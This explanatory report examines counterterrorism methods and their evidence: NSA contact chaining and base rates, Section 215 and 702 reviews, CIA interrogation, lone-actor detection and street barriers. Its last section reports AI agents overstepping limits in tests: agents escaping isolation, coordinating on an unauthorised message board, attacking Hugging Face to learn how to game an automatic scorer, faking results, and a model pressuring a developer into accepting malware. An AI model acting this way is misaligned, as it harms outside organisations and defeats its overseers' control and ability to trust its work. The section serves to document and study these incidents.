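The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, used an illustrative figure of 75 contacts per phone number in its *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014). Tracing contacts three steps out from one starting number, or seed, would then give 75 + 5,625 + 421,875, or about 428,000 numbers. The NSA used almost 300 seeds in 2012, so the board estimated that the results could have covered more than 120 million numbers. The real figure was probably lower, because people share contacts and the NSA removed some numbers that very many people call.

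The case for chaining is that it can reveal links nobody would otherwise look for. Suppose a suspect, A, occasionally calls B, and nothing about the calls seems odd. An investigator with only A's records would probably ignore B. But B's records might show regular calls to C, another suspect, and so reveal a link between A and C. The NSA's database also returned results almost at once and went back five years, whereas phone companies had to keep records for only 18 months.

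### Why a search of everyone mostly finds innocent people

Contact chaining starts from a suspect. A government could instead search everyone's data for patterns it thinks are typical of terrorists, but the *base rate*, the share of people who are plotting an attack, is so low that most people it flagged would be innocent.

Suppose that 3,000 of 300 million people are plotters, and that a test catches 90 per cent of plotters and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of everyone else. The test finds 2,700 plotters (3,000 × 0.9) and flags about 300,000 innocent people (299,997,000 × 0.001). The chance that a flagged person is a plotter is therefore

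2,700 ÷ (2,700 + 300,000) = 0.9 per cent.

The table varies the assumptions. All the figures are invented, and no known test for terrorist intentions is nearly this accurate.

| People searched | Plotters among them | Innocent people wrongly flagged | Plotters flagged | Share of those flagged who are plotters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 million | 3,000 | 0.1%, or 300,000 | 2,700 | 0.9% |
| 300 million | 3,000 | 0.01%, or 30,000 | 2,700 | 8% |
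| 100,000 contacts of known suspects | 100 | 0.1%, or 100 | 90 | 47% |

At the rate FBI agents opened assessments around 2010, they would need about 14 years to look into everyone flagged in the first row. The third row shows why it helps to start from known suspects, but each extra hop reduces that advantage. One plotter among a seed's 75 direct contacts is more than 1 per cent of them, but one among 428,000 people three hops out is a smaller share than the 1 in 100,000 in the first row.

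A National Research Council committee similarly found in 2008 that automated methods that work well against consumer fraud could not easily be applied to terrorism, and that success "may not be possible at all". Banks have many past frauds to learn from, and they can usually resolve a false alarm with a phone call.

The NSA told the board that it did not search the full database for patterns, so the base-rate problem does not explain the results of the Section 215 program. The rules did let analysts use other methods on the results of earlier searches, which the NSA kept in a separate store.

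### The claim of 54 successes

Two weeks after the first leak, President Obama said the NSA's programmes had averted at least 50 threats. General Keith Alexander, the NSA's director, soon put the figure at 54 "different terrorist-related activities", according to Slate (2014). In October 2013, Alexander agreed under questioning in the Senate that only 13 of the 54 had any connection to the United States.

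Only 12 of the 54 cases involved the phone records, and PCLOB examined each of them. In five, the records merely suggested that a foreign plot had no American link. In the other seven, they added or confirmed details about suspects that the FBI nearly always obtained by other means. The board found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the records made a concrete difference to the outcome.

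The government's preferred example was Najibullah Zazi's plot against the New York subway, but the email monitoring that exposed it was conducted under Section 702. The phone records' only concrete contribution was a previously unknown phone number for one of Zazi's accomplices, whom the FBI had already identified.

The strongest example was Basaaly Moalin, a San Diego resident. In 2007 the NSA found an indirect link between his phone and a number in Somalia that it associated with al-Shabaab. The FBI reopened an old investigation of him, and in 2013 a jury convicted Moalin and three others of sending money to the group. None of them was planning an attack. In 2020 a federal appeals court upheld the convictions but ruled that the NSA had collected his phone records illegally. The judges added that officials had given the public an exaggerated impression of how important the records were to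 the case.

Officials also argued that the programme could have exposed Khalid al-Mihdhar, the September 11 hijacker whom the FBI failed to find in 2001. In early 2000 the NSA listened to his calls to an al-Qaeda safe house in Yemen without knowing that he was in San Diego. The board replied that the NSA knew the safe house's number, so the government could have asked phone companies for records of calls to that number alone.

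Some officials compared the programme to fire insurance, which is worth having even if the house never burns. This is a fair reply to anyone who counts only foiled plots. But the records had given no warning of Zazi's plot, the Christmas Day bomb or the car bomb in Times Square, all of which the programme was meant to help detect. Three of the board's five members concluded that the programme was illegal and should end, and the other two disagreed.

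The same month, Bergen, Sterman and colleagues (2014), in *Do NSA's Bulk Surveillance Programs Stop Terrorists?*, traced how the investigations of 225 people charged with or linked to jihadist terrorism since 2001 had begun. Most began with traditional methods, such as informants and tips from families and communities. The phone records played an identifiable role in the cases of only four people (Moalin and his co-defendants), and Section 702 surveillance played an identifiable role in the cases of ten.

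A reviewer at the legal site Lawfare called the study "fatally flawed". It has two clear limits. Public records did not show what had prompted the investigations of 62 people, more than a quarter of the total. And its sample, mainly people charged in the United States, provides little evidence about attacks stopped abroad, where Section 702's targets are.

### The smaller replacement

In June 2015 Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act, which ended the bulk collection of phone records that November. The phone companies kept the records, and the NSA needed the court's approval to request those within two hops of a suspect's number. Under this narrower system the NSA still received 434 million call records for 11 targets in 2018, according to the intelligence agencies' annual report, although many were duplicates.

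The NSA shut the system down in early 2019 after companies repeatedly sent it records it had no right to receive. A later PCLOB report found that the system had cost $100 million over four years and had only twice given the FBI information it did not already have. One of those two leads prompted an investigation. The legal authority expired in March 2020, and Congress has not revived it.

### What reviews found about Section 702 and British powers

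The board reached a very different conclusion about Section 702, which its members agreed in July 2014 was valuable. They reported that more than a quarter of the NSA's reports on international terrorism used information from the programme, and that in about 30 cases it was the first source to identify unknown terrorists or plots. In 2023 the board again found the programme valuable, but a three-member majority saw little evidence that the FBI's searches for Americans' messages were useful. The majority recommended requiring a judge's approval for those searches, and the other two members objected.

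The findings probably differ partly because the programmes add different information. An email asking how to mix explosives can reveal a plot by itself, while a phone record shows only that two numbers were in contact. The FBI could also usually get the same record from the phone company once it had a suspect.

Britain's review was more favourable to bulk collection. In 2016 the government asked David Anderson whether its agencies needed the bulk powers in a bill before Parliament. He and three security-cleared colleagues examined about 60 case studies. Anderson found a proven case for intercepting messages in bulk, for collecting phone and internet records, and for holding large sets of personal data. He found a distinct but not yet proven case for hacking devices in bulk. He also concluded that other methods often could not have achieved the same results, or would have been slower or more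 dangerous.

Anderson's findings do not show that the American board was wrong about phone records, since the two countries' agencies had different data and alternatives. Ministers had asked him only whether the powers were useful, while the board also weighed whether they justified the loss of privacy. Both reviews relied heavily on cases the agencies supplied. In 2021 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Britain's earlier system of bulk interception lacked adequate safeguards.

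### Improper searches of Americans' data

Both American programmes broke their own rules on a large scale. In January 2009 the government told the surveillance court that the NSA had been comparing each day's phone records with a list of 17,835 numbers, only 1,935 of which had met the required standard of suspicion. The board found no evidence of deliberate abuse in the phone programme and attributed the violations to its size and technical complexity.

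The FBI's misuse of Section 702 data is harder to excuse in that way. Its staff may use an American's name, phone number or email address to search messages the NSA has collected, without a warrant. *The Writ Rides the Defense Bill*, from the pseudonymous newsletter Locke Step, reports that an April 2022 court opinion counted more than 278,000 improper searches. They included searches for people arrested at the George Floyd protests, suspects in the attack on the Capitol of 6 January 2021, and 19,000 donors to one congressional campaign. The Justice Department found that only eight of the search terms used for the donors had enough connection to foreign influence to justify a search.

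The FBI tightened its rules in 2021 and 2022, and the number of searches for Americans fell from as many as 3.4 million a year to about 57,000 in 2023, though the counting method also changed. In April 2024 Congress renewed Section 702 for two years and wrote many of the new rules into law. FBI staff now need approval from a supervisor or lawyer for these searches and must record their reasons. An amendment requiring a warrant for them failed in the House on a 212 to 212 tie.

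In March 2026 the surveillance court objected to software filters that let analysts pick out Americans' messages without the approvals and records that the 2024 law requires, according to press accounts summarised in IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance*. The government missed a legal deadline in September to publish the ruling or a summary of it. The FBI reports that about 99 per cent of its searches for Americans follow the rules. But Homeland Security News Wire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* notes that auditors could not check searches that the filters left out of the log, so the true rate may be lower.

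### The lapse of Section 702

Section 702 was due to expire in April 2026, and Congress extended it only until June. The House voted 235 to 191 on 29 April to renew it until 2029, but on 5 June the Senate voted 52 to 47 against taking up the bill, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*. On 11 June the House rejected a short extension by 218 votes to 198. Most Democrats opposed it because President Trump had made Bill Pulte, a housing regulator, the acting intelligence director. Some Republicans opposed it because it did not require warrants.

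The law lapsed on 12 June, but collection continued because the court had approved the year's rules in March, and the government may keep collecting under them until March 2027. Jay Clayton, who became intelligence director in July, testified in November that the lapse had caused no substantial drop in the amount of foreign communications collected, though he warned that companies might start to refuse requests. The lapse therefore does not show how much the programme prevents.

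The administration wants Congress to restore the law before the end of the year. As of 18 November, negotiators had not decided whether to add it to the annual defence bill, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). More than two dozen advocacy groups oppose adding it because members would not get a separate vote on warrants. Supporters of a warrant requirement argue that Americans do not lose their constitutional rights by writing to a foreigner. The government replies that it has already collected the messages lawfully. A federal judge in Brooklyn has ruled that the FBI's warrantless searches for one American resident's messages were unconstitutional, though she let prosecutors keep the evidence.

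### The CIA's interrogation programme

After September 2001 the CIA also tried to get information from people it had captured and held in secret prisons abroad. In August 2002 Justice Department lawyers approved ten techniques for use on Abu Zubaydah, whom the CIA believed to be a senior al-Qaeda leader. They included slamming him against a flexible wall, shutting him in a box, keeping him awake for days, and waterboarding, which makes a person feel they are drowning. Interrogators waterboarded him at least 83 times that month. In March 2003 they waterboarded Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, the chief planner of the September 11 attacks, 183 times.

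The Senate Intelligence Committee's staff spent years reading more than six million pages of CIA documents, and the committee published a summary of about 500 pages in December 2014. According to the summary, the CIA held 119 prisoners, used harsh interrogation techniques on at least 39 of them, and held at least 26 who did not meet its own standard for detention. Gul Rahman, an Afghan prisoner, died in November 2002, probably of hypothermia, after guards left him chained and half naked on a concrete floor. The programme cost well over $300 million, not counting staff.

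The committee concluded that the techniques were not an effective way to get intelligence, and that the CIA had misled the White House, Congress and the Justice Department about them. It examined the 20 successes that the agency cited most often and found each claim wrong in some fundamental respect. In some cases the CIA already had the information from other sources, and in others the prisoner had given it before the harsh treatment began. In April 2002, months before the CIA waterboarded him, Abu Zubaydah described the would-be bomber José Padilla to FBI agents.

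In its written response, the CIA accepted that it had run the programme badly, especially at first, had held people it should not have held and had made some inaccurate claims, but it denied deliberately misleading anyone. It maintained that prisoners subjected to the techniques had provided information that helped to stop attacks and capture terrorists. Its director, John Brennan, said it was "unknowable" whether they had done so because of the techniques. The committee's Republican minority rejected the main findings and pointed out that the staff had not interviewed the CIA officers involved. The staff had worked from documents because those officers were under criminal investigation.

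The search for Osama bin Laden shows how hard the dispute is to settle. The CIA found him by following his courier. According to the committee, the agency had learned much about the courier from other sources, and the prisoner who gave the most accurate information, Hassan Ghul, did so before interrogators used harsh techniques on him. The CIA answered that prisoners who had undergone the techniques helped it see the courier's importance, partly because two of them told implausible lies about him. Nobody can know what those prisoners would have said under ordinary questioning.

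Brennan's position also undermines the case for the techniques, because if nobody can tell whether they worked, their defenders cannot show that they were necessary. Ordinary interrogation had produced results, and coercion can produce falsehoods. Ibn al-Shaykh al-Libi, whom the CIA sent to Egypt in 2002, told interrogators that Iraq had trained al-Qaeda members to use chemical and biological weapons. Colin Powell repeated the claim in his speech to the UN Security Council. Al-Libi later withdrew it and said he had invented it to escape abuse.

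Torture is illegal whether or not it works. The United States ratified the UN Convention against Torture in 1994, and the treaty allows no exception for war or emergency. Obama ended the CIA's programme in January 2009. A prosecutor closed his investigation of the agency in 2012 without charging anyone, and in 2015 Congress limited all government interrogators to the methods in the army's field manual. The coerced statements have also helped delay the trial of Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, because lawyers have spent years arguing over which evidence those statements tainted. In July 2025, more than 22 years after his capture, an appeals court threw out his agreement to plead guilty.

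## Lone attackers and the limits of tracking networks

Contact chaining and interrogation depend on one plotter leading investigators to others, so they help much less against a *lone actor*, a person who plans and carries out an attack without direction from a group.

### Why a larger plot is easier to expose

Each member of a plot can give it away, for example by confiding in an informant or sending a message that the police intercept. If each of n members independently has the same chance p of exposing the plot, the formula for layers of aviation security becomes

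P(exposed) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Members of the plot | Chance of exposure if p is 10% | Chance of exposure if p is 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 30% |
| 2 | 19% | 51% |
| 4 | 34% | 76% |
| 10 | 65% | 97% |

The chances are not really independent, because members who train together share the same good or bad habits, and relatives may be less likely than strangers to betray each other. But larger groups do leave more for the police to find. *Lone Actor Terrorist Attack Planning and Preparation* (Schuurman, Bakker and colleagues, 2018) cites a count of 476 American incidents, in which groups carried out three times as many preparatory acts as lone actors.

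### How often lone actors attack and how many they kill

The sociologist Ramón Spaaij found that lone actors carried out only 1.8 per cent of terrorist attacks in 15 countries between 1968 and 2010, a period when groups such as the Provisional IRA were very active. Lone attacks had become more frequent by 2015, according to Craciunas and Muro (2025). The Institute for Economics & Peace's *Global Terrorism Index 2026* (2026) reports that lone actors carried out 93 per cent of fatal attacks in the West over the past five years, and were three times as likely to succeed as groups of two or more. The ratio is similar in the table's last column, where a lone attacker escapes exposure 70 per cent of the time and a group of four 24 per cent.

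These percentages exaggerate the change, because Spaaij counted all attacks and the institute counted only fatal ones. Lone actors succeed more often, so their share of fatal attacks is larger than their share of plots. If they are three times as likely to succeed as groups, they would carry out 93 per cent of fatal attacks with only about 82 per cent of plots.

Lone attackers have usually killed fewer people per attack. Spaaij's data show 0.62 deaths per lone attack, against 1.6 for all terrorist attacks in the same countries, according to War on the Rocks. *Deadlier in the U.S.?* (Phillips, 2015) found that the United States was an exception, with lone attackers usually deadlier than groups. Phillips argues that strong American counterterrorism makes organised attacks harder. In Good Authority's *Are lone wolves or terrorist groups more deadly* (2016), he adds that easier access to high-capacity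 weapons might explain why American lone attackers kill more people than those elsewhere. Both explanations could be true, because a rifle lets one person do damage that would otherwise require several people.

### What friends and relatives knew

A lone attacker has no accomplices to betray him, but other people often know about his beliefs or plans. Gill, Horgan and Deckert (2014), in *Bombing Alone*, studied 119 people who had carried out or planned lone attacks and found no common profile. In 79 per cent of cases others knew of the person's extremist ideology, and in 64 per cent family or friends knew that he intended to commit terrorism. In 58 per cent somebody knew specific details of his preparations.

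Schuurman and Bakker's study examined 55 lone actors in more detail. It found that 86 per cent had told others about their convictions, 58 per cent had given the impression that they intended violence, and 26 per cent had revealed a specific plan. Only about a quarter took any steps to keep the plot secret. A 2016 European study by RUSI, a London defence think tank, found that only 46 per cent of perpetrators showed outward signs of their beliefs or intentions. Schuurman and his co-authors mostly chose cases with plenty of information about the preparations, so their sample probably overrepresents attackers who talked.

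Schuurman, Lindekilde and colleagues (2017) argue in *End of the Lone Wolf* that truly lone attackers are rare. Most of the people they studied had ties to other extremists, online or in person, and just under a third had practical help. Terry Nichols, for example, helped Timothy McVeigh acquire the explosives and build the bomb that killed 168 people in Oklahoma City in 1995. The exceptions matter because attackers who hide their preparations well tend to be the deadliest. One was Anders Breivik, who killed 77 people in Norway on 22 July 2011.

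The exposure formula can include people who know something but are not part of the plot. Suppose a lone attacker has a 10 per cent chance of giving himself away, and five friends or relatives have seen warning signs. If each of them has a 10 per cent chance of telling the police, the chance of exposure rises to 47 per cent. If each has a 30 per cent chance, it rises to 85 per cent. Police can therefore gain a lot by making relatives more willing to call. The Southport attacker's parents did not call the police. A mother who expects a call to lead to a sting and a 25-year sentence has good reason to stay silent. Help that does not begin with an arrest, like the mentoring in Britain's Channel programme, gives relatives a less drastic choice.

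However, families may not hear the most important details. Court records of 31 American plots inspired by the Islamic State show that plotters expressed general support mostly in public writing, but tended to reveal their intentions and plans in conversation with people they believed were fellow supporters. Some of those people were undercover FBI agents, which supports using such agents to listen, but not to propose the crime.

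More tips also mean more false alarms, because so few people are plotters. *The Base Rate Study* compared lone-actor terrorists with 2,108 members of the public and found that the terrorists were more likely to have a criminal record, a diagnosed mental disorder or no job, but millions of harmless people also fit that description.

*Threat assessment* tries to deal with this by looking at how a person's behaviour is changing. Police officers and psychologists may use a checklist such as TRAP-18, described in *Assessing the threat of lone-actor terrorism* (Guldimann and Meloy, 2020). It has eight warning behaviours that suggest an attack may be near, such as researching a target, and ten longer-term characteristics. *The Tree of Life Synagogue Attack* (Amman, Kupper and Meloy, 2026) applied it to Robert Bowers, who killed 11 people at a Pittsburgh synagogue in 2018, and found 72 per cent of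 the indicators present. The researchers scored him after the attack, though, and one of them, Meloy, developed the checklist. A high score for a known killer also does not show how many harmless people would score as high.

### Three attackers the FBI had already examined

Schuurman and Bakker's study found that the authorities suspected 27 per cent of lone actors of involvement in terrorism while they were preparing their attacks. The FBI had looked into the attackers in three of the worst American cases and let them go.

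On 5 November 2009 Major Nidal Hasan, an army psychiatrist, shot dead 13 people at Fort Hood in Texas. Months earlier, FBI agents in San Diego who were monitoring the preacher Anwar al-Awlaki had noticed Hasan's emails to him and asked the Washington task force to look into Hasan. In May 2009 the Washington officers decided not to interview Hasan or his superiors because they thought doing so might harm his career. Hettena writes in *San Diego FBI, Nidal Hasan, and the Webster Report* that the decision infuriated the San Diego agents.

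An independent commission led by William Webster, a former director of both the FBI and the CIA, found in 2012 that the Washington officers had also feared that an interview would reveal the FBI's access to Awlaki's messages. San Diego's reviewers did not connect Hasan's later emails with his first ones. The blog emptywheel's *It's Not Just Whether Nidal Hasan's Emails Stuck Out* (2012) argues that the emails were not an obvious warning among everything else the reviewers had to read, and points out that they also missed the significance of Awlaki's contacts with the Christmas Day bomber. This is a fair defence of the reviewers but a weaker one of the Washington officers, who already had Hasan's name and could have spoken to his colleagues. Senator Joseph Lieberman, in *A Ticking Time Bomb*, criticised the Defense Department for ignoring Hasan's public displays of extremism.

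In 2011 Russian intelligence warned the FBI about Tamerlan Tsarnaev, a young Chechen immigrant living near Boston. An agent interviewed him, found no link to terrorism and closed the assessment. Tsarnaev flew to Russia in January 2012 and stayed for six months, but the FBI did not reopen the case. On 15 April 2013 he and his younger brother bombed the Boston Marathon, killing three people and injuring more than 260. Four inspectors general reviewed the case and, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Report faults FBI work before Boston Marathon attack* (2014), criticised the FBI for not making a more thorough assessment, but they did not conclude that one would have prevented the bombing. The director of the National Counterterrorism Center wrote that the review had revealed nothing that would have exposed the plot, according to Courthouse News.

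Omar Mateen, a security guard, killed 49 people at a gay nightclub in Orlando on 12 June 2016 and pledged allegiance to the Islamic State during the attack. The FBI had investigated him for ten months, starting in 2013, after he told co-workers that he had links to terrorists. Agents interviewed him twice, used informants, followed him and put him on a watchlist. They found no plot, closed the case in 2014 and took him off the list. They questioned him again that year about a suicide bomber who had attended the same mosque. He bought his rifle and pistol legally shortly before the attack.

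Orlando is the hardest of these cases for preemption, because FBI agents had taken most of the steps that reviewers found had been missed before the Fort Hood and Boston attacks. The FBI cannot watch everyone it has once suspected. If following one person around the clock takes 20 officers, following the subjects of the 1,986 assessments that led to further investigation around 2010 would take about 39,700 officers, three times as many agents as the FBI has.

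A cheaper option is to keep an alert on a closed case for a few years, so that a trip abroad or a gun purchase prompts another review. If Mateen had bought a gun while he was on the watchlist, the FBI would have been alerted. But most people with closed cases are innocent, and a longer list would expose more of them to the kind of harm that people on the no-fly list have suffered.

### Lorries and street barriers

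Mohamed Lahouaiej-Bouhlel had no file with the French intelligence services. On 14 July 2016 he drove a rented 19-tonne lorry through a crowd that had been watching fireworks on the seafront in Nice, killing 86 people. He had driven the lorry along the same promenade in the days before, although the city restricted heavy vehicles there. No solid barrier protected the pavement. In 2022 a court convicted eight people in connection with the attack, including two of his friends for taking part in a terrorist conspiracy.

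Many cities then installed bollards and concrete blocks, which can stop a car. In May 2017, steel bollards in New York's Times Square stopped a driver with no terrorist motive who had run down pedestrians, killing one. But bollards protect only the street behind them, and a driver can choose another. This form of transference is easier than most because it requires no new skill.

New Orleans installed retractable bollards on Bourbon Street after the attack in Nice, but they jammed on Mardi Gras beads and other debris. On 1 January 2025 they were out of service while workers replaced them in time for the Super Bowl that February. At about 3:15 that morning, Shamsud-Din Jabbar, an army veteran who had declared his support for the Islamic State, drove a rented pickup truck round a police car blocking the street and along the pavement. He killed 14 people before police shot him. A security consultant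 had warned in 2019 that the bollards were unreliable, and the city also owned portable barriers that it did not use that night.

Changes to vehicles can protect people on every street. In December 2016 a man drove a stolen lorry into a Berlin Christmas market, killing 12 people at the time. German media reported that the lorry's automatic emergency brakes had stopped it after about 70 to 80 metres. The brakes can't be credited with the whole difference in deaths between Berlin and Nice, because the crowds and routes were too different. But such brakes also prevent ordinary accidents, so they may be worth their cost even if nobody attacks.

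### Limits on bomb ingredients

The European Union has restricted public sales of some chemicals used in home-made bombs since 2014. Stricter rules took effect in 2021 and require sellers to report suspicious purchases within 24 hours. In the United States, Congress ordered controls on one type of fertiliser in 2007, but the Department of Homeland Security never put them into effect.

These rules are target hardening, but sellers' reports can also provide tips for preemption. A tip helps only if somebody follows it up. Before Breivik's attacks, Norwegian customs officers sent the security service his name after he bought chemicals from a Polish supplier, but the service did not investigate him in time.

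Nobody has measured how many attackers gave up bombs because of such limits. Guns were already the most common weapon among the lone actors in Schuurman and Bakker's study, most of whom were active before the European restrictions. In 2014 the Islamic State urged supporters in the West to attack with cars, knives or whatever else they had, so some attackers who used simple methods were following instructions. The clearest example of a switch followed an accidental explosion in August 2017, which destroyed the house where a group in Catalonia was making bombs. Over the next two days, the surviving members attacked Barcelona and Cambrils with vehicles and knives, killing 16 people, probably fewer than their bombs would have killed.

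Simpler methods do not always kill fewer people. Three recent attacks combined bombs with something simpler:

| Attack | Killed by bombs | Killed by the simpler method |
|---|---|---|
| Norway, July 2011 | 8 | 69, with guns |
| New Orleans, January 2025 | 0 | 14, with a pickup truck |
| Bondi Beach, Sydney, December 2025 | 0 | 15, with guns |

The bombs in New Orleans and Sydney failed to explode, which may partly reflect how hard it is for amateurs to build them. Limits on bomb ingredients are therefore most useful against the worst attacks, such as McVeigh's, which killed about twice as many people as the lorry attack in Nice. They do much less to reduce deaths where an attacker can easily get a rifle.

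### Bondi Beach and the latest figures

On 14 December 2025 a father and son opened fire on about 1,000 people at a Hanukkah celebration at Bondi Beach. They killed 15 people and injured more than 40 in Australia's deadliest terrorist attack. The father, Sajid Akram, owned his guns legally. The Australian security service had examined the son, Naveed, in 2019 because of his associates and judged that he posed no continuing threat.

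The Bondi attack had two attackers, so it falls outside most definitions of lone-actor terrorism. Under the formula, a two-person plot is almost twice as likely to be exposed as a single attacker's. But a father and son who live together have little need to send messages and little reason to inform on each other. The Australian government responded with plans to buy back guns and pass stricter laws against hate speech. The buyback would make this kind of attack harder for anyone, including people unknown to the security service.

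Terrorists killed 57 people in the West in 2025, up from 15 in 2024 but well below the peak of 194 in 2016, according to the Institute for Economics & Peace. In both 2025 and 2016, two attacks caused more than half of the deaths. Those in New Orleans and Bondi killed 29 people in 2025, and those in Nice and Orlando killed 135 in 2016. Much of the fall since 2016 followed the Islamic State's loss of its territory, and no study has separated the effect of that loss from the effect of barriers or policing.

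The institute also says that average deaths per attack fell from about 3.5 in 2017 to just over one in 2025, but its own counts show a slight rise. It lists 146 deaths in 176 attacks in 2017, or 0.8 per attack, and 57 deaths in 53 attacks in 2025, or 1.1.

Between 2022 and 2025 the police foiled 97 per cent of known plots involving a minor, compared with 68 per cent of those involving only adults. The institute attributes the difference to poorer planning by minors. Both rates, like the British count of disrupted plots, depend on what the police call a plot, which is especially hard to decide when a teenager has only talked about violence.

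## AI agents as attackers: incidents and proposed defences, 2025–2026

Most lone attackers are limited by how much one person can do. In September 2025 the American AI company Anthropic discovered that a hacking group had overcome a similar limit by giving most of its work to AI agents. Since then, agents have also broken into organisations that nobody had told them to attack.

### What agents can do

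The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, sets them hacking tasks graded by the experience a person would need. In 2023 models could barely complete the apprentice-level tasks. By spring 2026 the best models completed almost all of those and up to 73 per cent of the expert tasks, which require about ten years' experience, according to a report by Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. In April 2026 the AI Security Institute also found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could each complete a simulated 32-step network intrusion without human help.

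The institute cautioned that the simulated networks were small and weakly defended. But three months later, OpenAI's agents broke into a technology company's live systems, and both developers have since built stronger models. The April results therefore probably understate what agents can do now.

Agents could also let a group pursue thousands of intrusions at once, while a team of human hackers can manage only a few. Ordinary self-spreading malware repeats the same steps everywhere, so one software fix can stop it, but an agent can try something else when a step fails.

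### Agents directed by people

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed a hacking campaign from that September and attributed it to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The hackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 technology companies, financial firms, government agencies and infrastructure operators, and broke into a few of them. Agents did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, and people made the main decisions. Claude claimed to find passwords that did not work, which slowed the hackers down. Anthropic noticed the misuse, closed the accounts, warned affected organisations and informed the authorities.

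Most of what is known about the campaign comes from Anthropic, which could see it only because the hackers used its service. If they had run a freely downloadable model on their own computers, no AI company could have noticed them or cut them off.

In June 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team documented Russian state hackers using malware that got its next commands from a language model during an attack. In February 2026 researchers discovered that somebody had used Claude and OpenAI's models to break into Mexican government bodies and water utilities.

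### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, during a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability and meant to keep the agents isolated from the internet. The following sequence comes from OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

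| Date in 2026 | What people noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | An OpenAI team saw agents using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission | The leaders responsible for security incidents still did not grasp the board's significance in early July |
| 27 June | Monitoring software flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's research network | Staff traced it to a hacking test and advised that the test need not stop |
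| 5 July | An internal service had failed, and staff found that agents had taken control of it | OpenAI took it offline, tightened access and restarted the tests on 7 July |
| About 13 July | Hugging Face found an intruder in its systems | It removed the intruder, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and told the police |
| 19 July | OpenAI's monitoring flagged more unusual activity | Staff began an investigation |
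| 20 July | OpenAI and Hugging Face found that they were investigating the same credentials | OpenAI stopped the test and made the attack public the next day |
| 25 July | | OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model involved and of models derived from it |

OpenAI conceded that some early signals could have triggered a response sooner. The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private collections of code. Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with the public models on its site.

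OpenAI let two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, which studies how to control such systems, examine what the agents had done. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had used a message board that OpenAI had not authorised, and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. In the reasoning they wrote out as they worked, agents acknowledged that the attack was unethical and outside their task, then joined because it might help the other agents.

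OpenAI had accidentally given many agents tasks that were impossible to complete. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) said that the models attacked Hugging Face to get the test's solutions. Wijk and his co-authors concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so they could trick it into passing them. The three researchers had only six days at OpenAI, focused on the period from 7 to 13 July, and did not check OpenAI's own report. OpenAI did not pay them, but it could remove non-public information from what they published.

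The attack probably ended both because Hugging Face expelled the agents and because many of the test runs had ended. Activity had already dropped sharply by the morning of 12 July, when the runs of all the main coordinators the researchers had identified were over. The agents had also found little that would help them cheat.

Hugging Face had spotted the intrusion with AI software that sorts security alerts. Its staff then asked commercial AI models to analyse the attack, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The company instead used GLM-5.2, a freely downloadable model, to reconstruct more than 17,000 recorded events in hours rather than days.

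### Break-ins that came to light later

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during security tests. It found the cases by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs, a rate of about one case in every 47,000 runs. *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) reported that Anthropic later found a fourth case. In one incident an agent published a malicious software package on PyPI, a public library for programmers. The package ran on 15 real systems in about an hour before PyPI removed it, according to SC Media's *AI agents breach production systems, spread malware in major exploits*.

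Meta and Google also disclosed break-ins during tests. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* separates OpenAI's case, in which agents worked around their restrictions, from those of Anthropic, Google and Meta, which blamed test environments mistakenly left connected to the internet. Anthropic's models had been told they were attacking a fictional network, so much of the blame lies with the people who set up the tests.

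Misconfigured tests do not explain every incident. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute in the summer of 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 invented identities to pressure a real software developer into accepting malware. *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety Since the Attack on Hugging Face* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the model it was dealing with real people, but found it "very difficult to shift" from the attack.

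The time between an incident and its disclosure varied widely:

| Target | When it happened | How it came to light | When it became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 30 organisations (hackers using Claude) | September 2025 | Anthropic noticed the misuse | November 2025 |
| Three companies (Google's Gemini) | May 2026 | Google confirmed it after *The Wall Street Journal* asked | 18 September 2026 |
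| Canada's national library and archives (failed attempts) | 28 May and 9 June 2026 | Transluce, a research lab, found the attempts | 28 September 2026 |
| Australia's Medicare statistics portal | 18 June 2026 | OpenAI learned of it in August and told the government in September | 24 September 2026 |
| Hugging Face | 10 to 13 July 2026 | Hugging Face detected it | 16 July 2026 |

Hugging Face is the only target in the table known to have detected an intrusion itself. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the Medicare breach after a phone call with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and complained that the company had taken too long to reveal it. The portal held only aggregate figures on health spending and drug subsidies, and the government said the agent had not seen personal information. Transluce could not confidently link the Canadian attempts to OpenAI, but said they resembled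 activity it had attributed to the company's agents.

Published totals are hard to compare because they count different things:

- Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of security incidents.
- METR had documented 44 cases across the major developers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, but these include agents that faked results as well as agents that broke out of tests.
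- OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations that its agents might have affected.
- OpenAI's public page listed 19 incidents, according to Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI*. Most took place in May or June, and OpenAI identified or published them months later.

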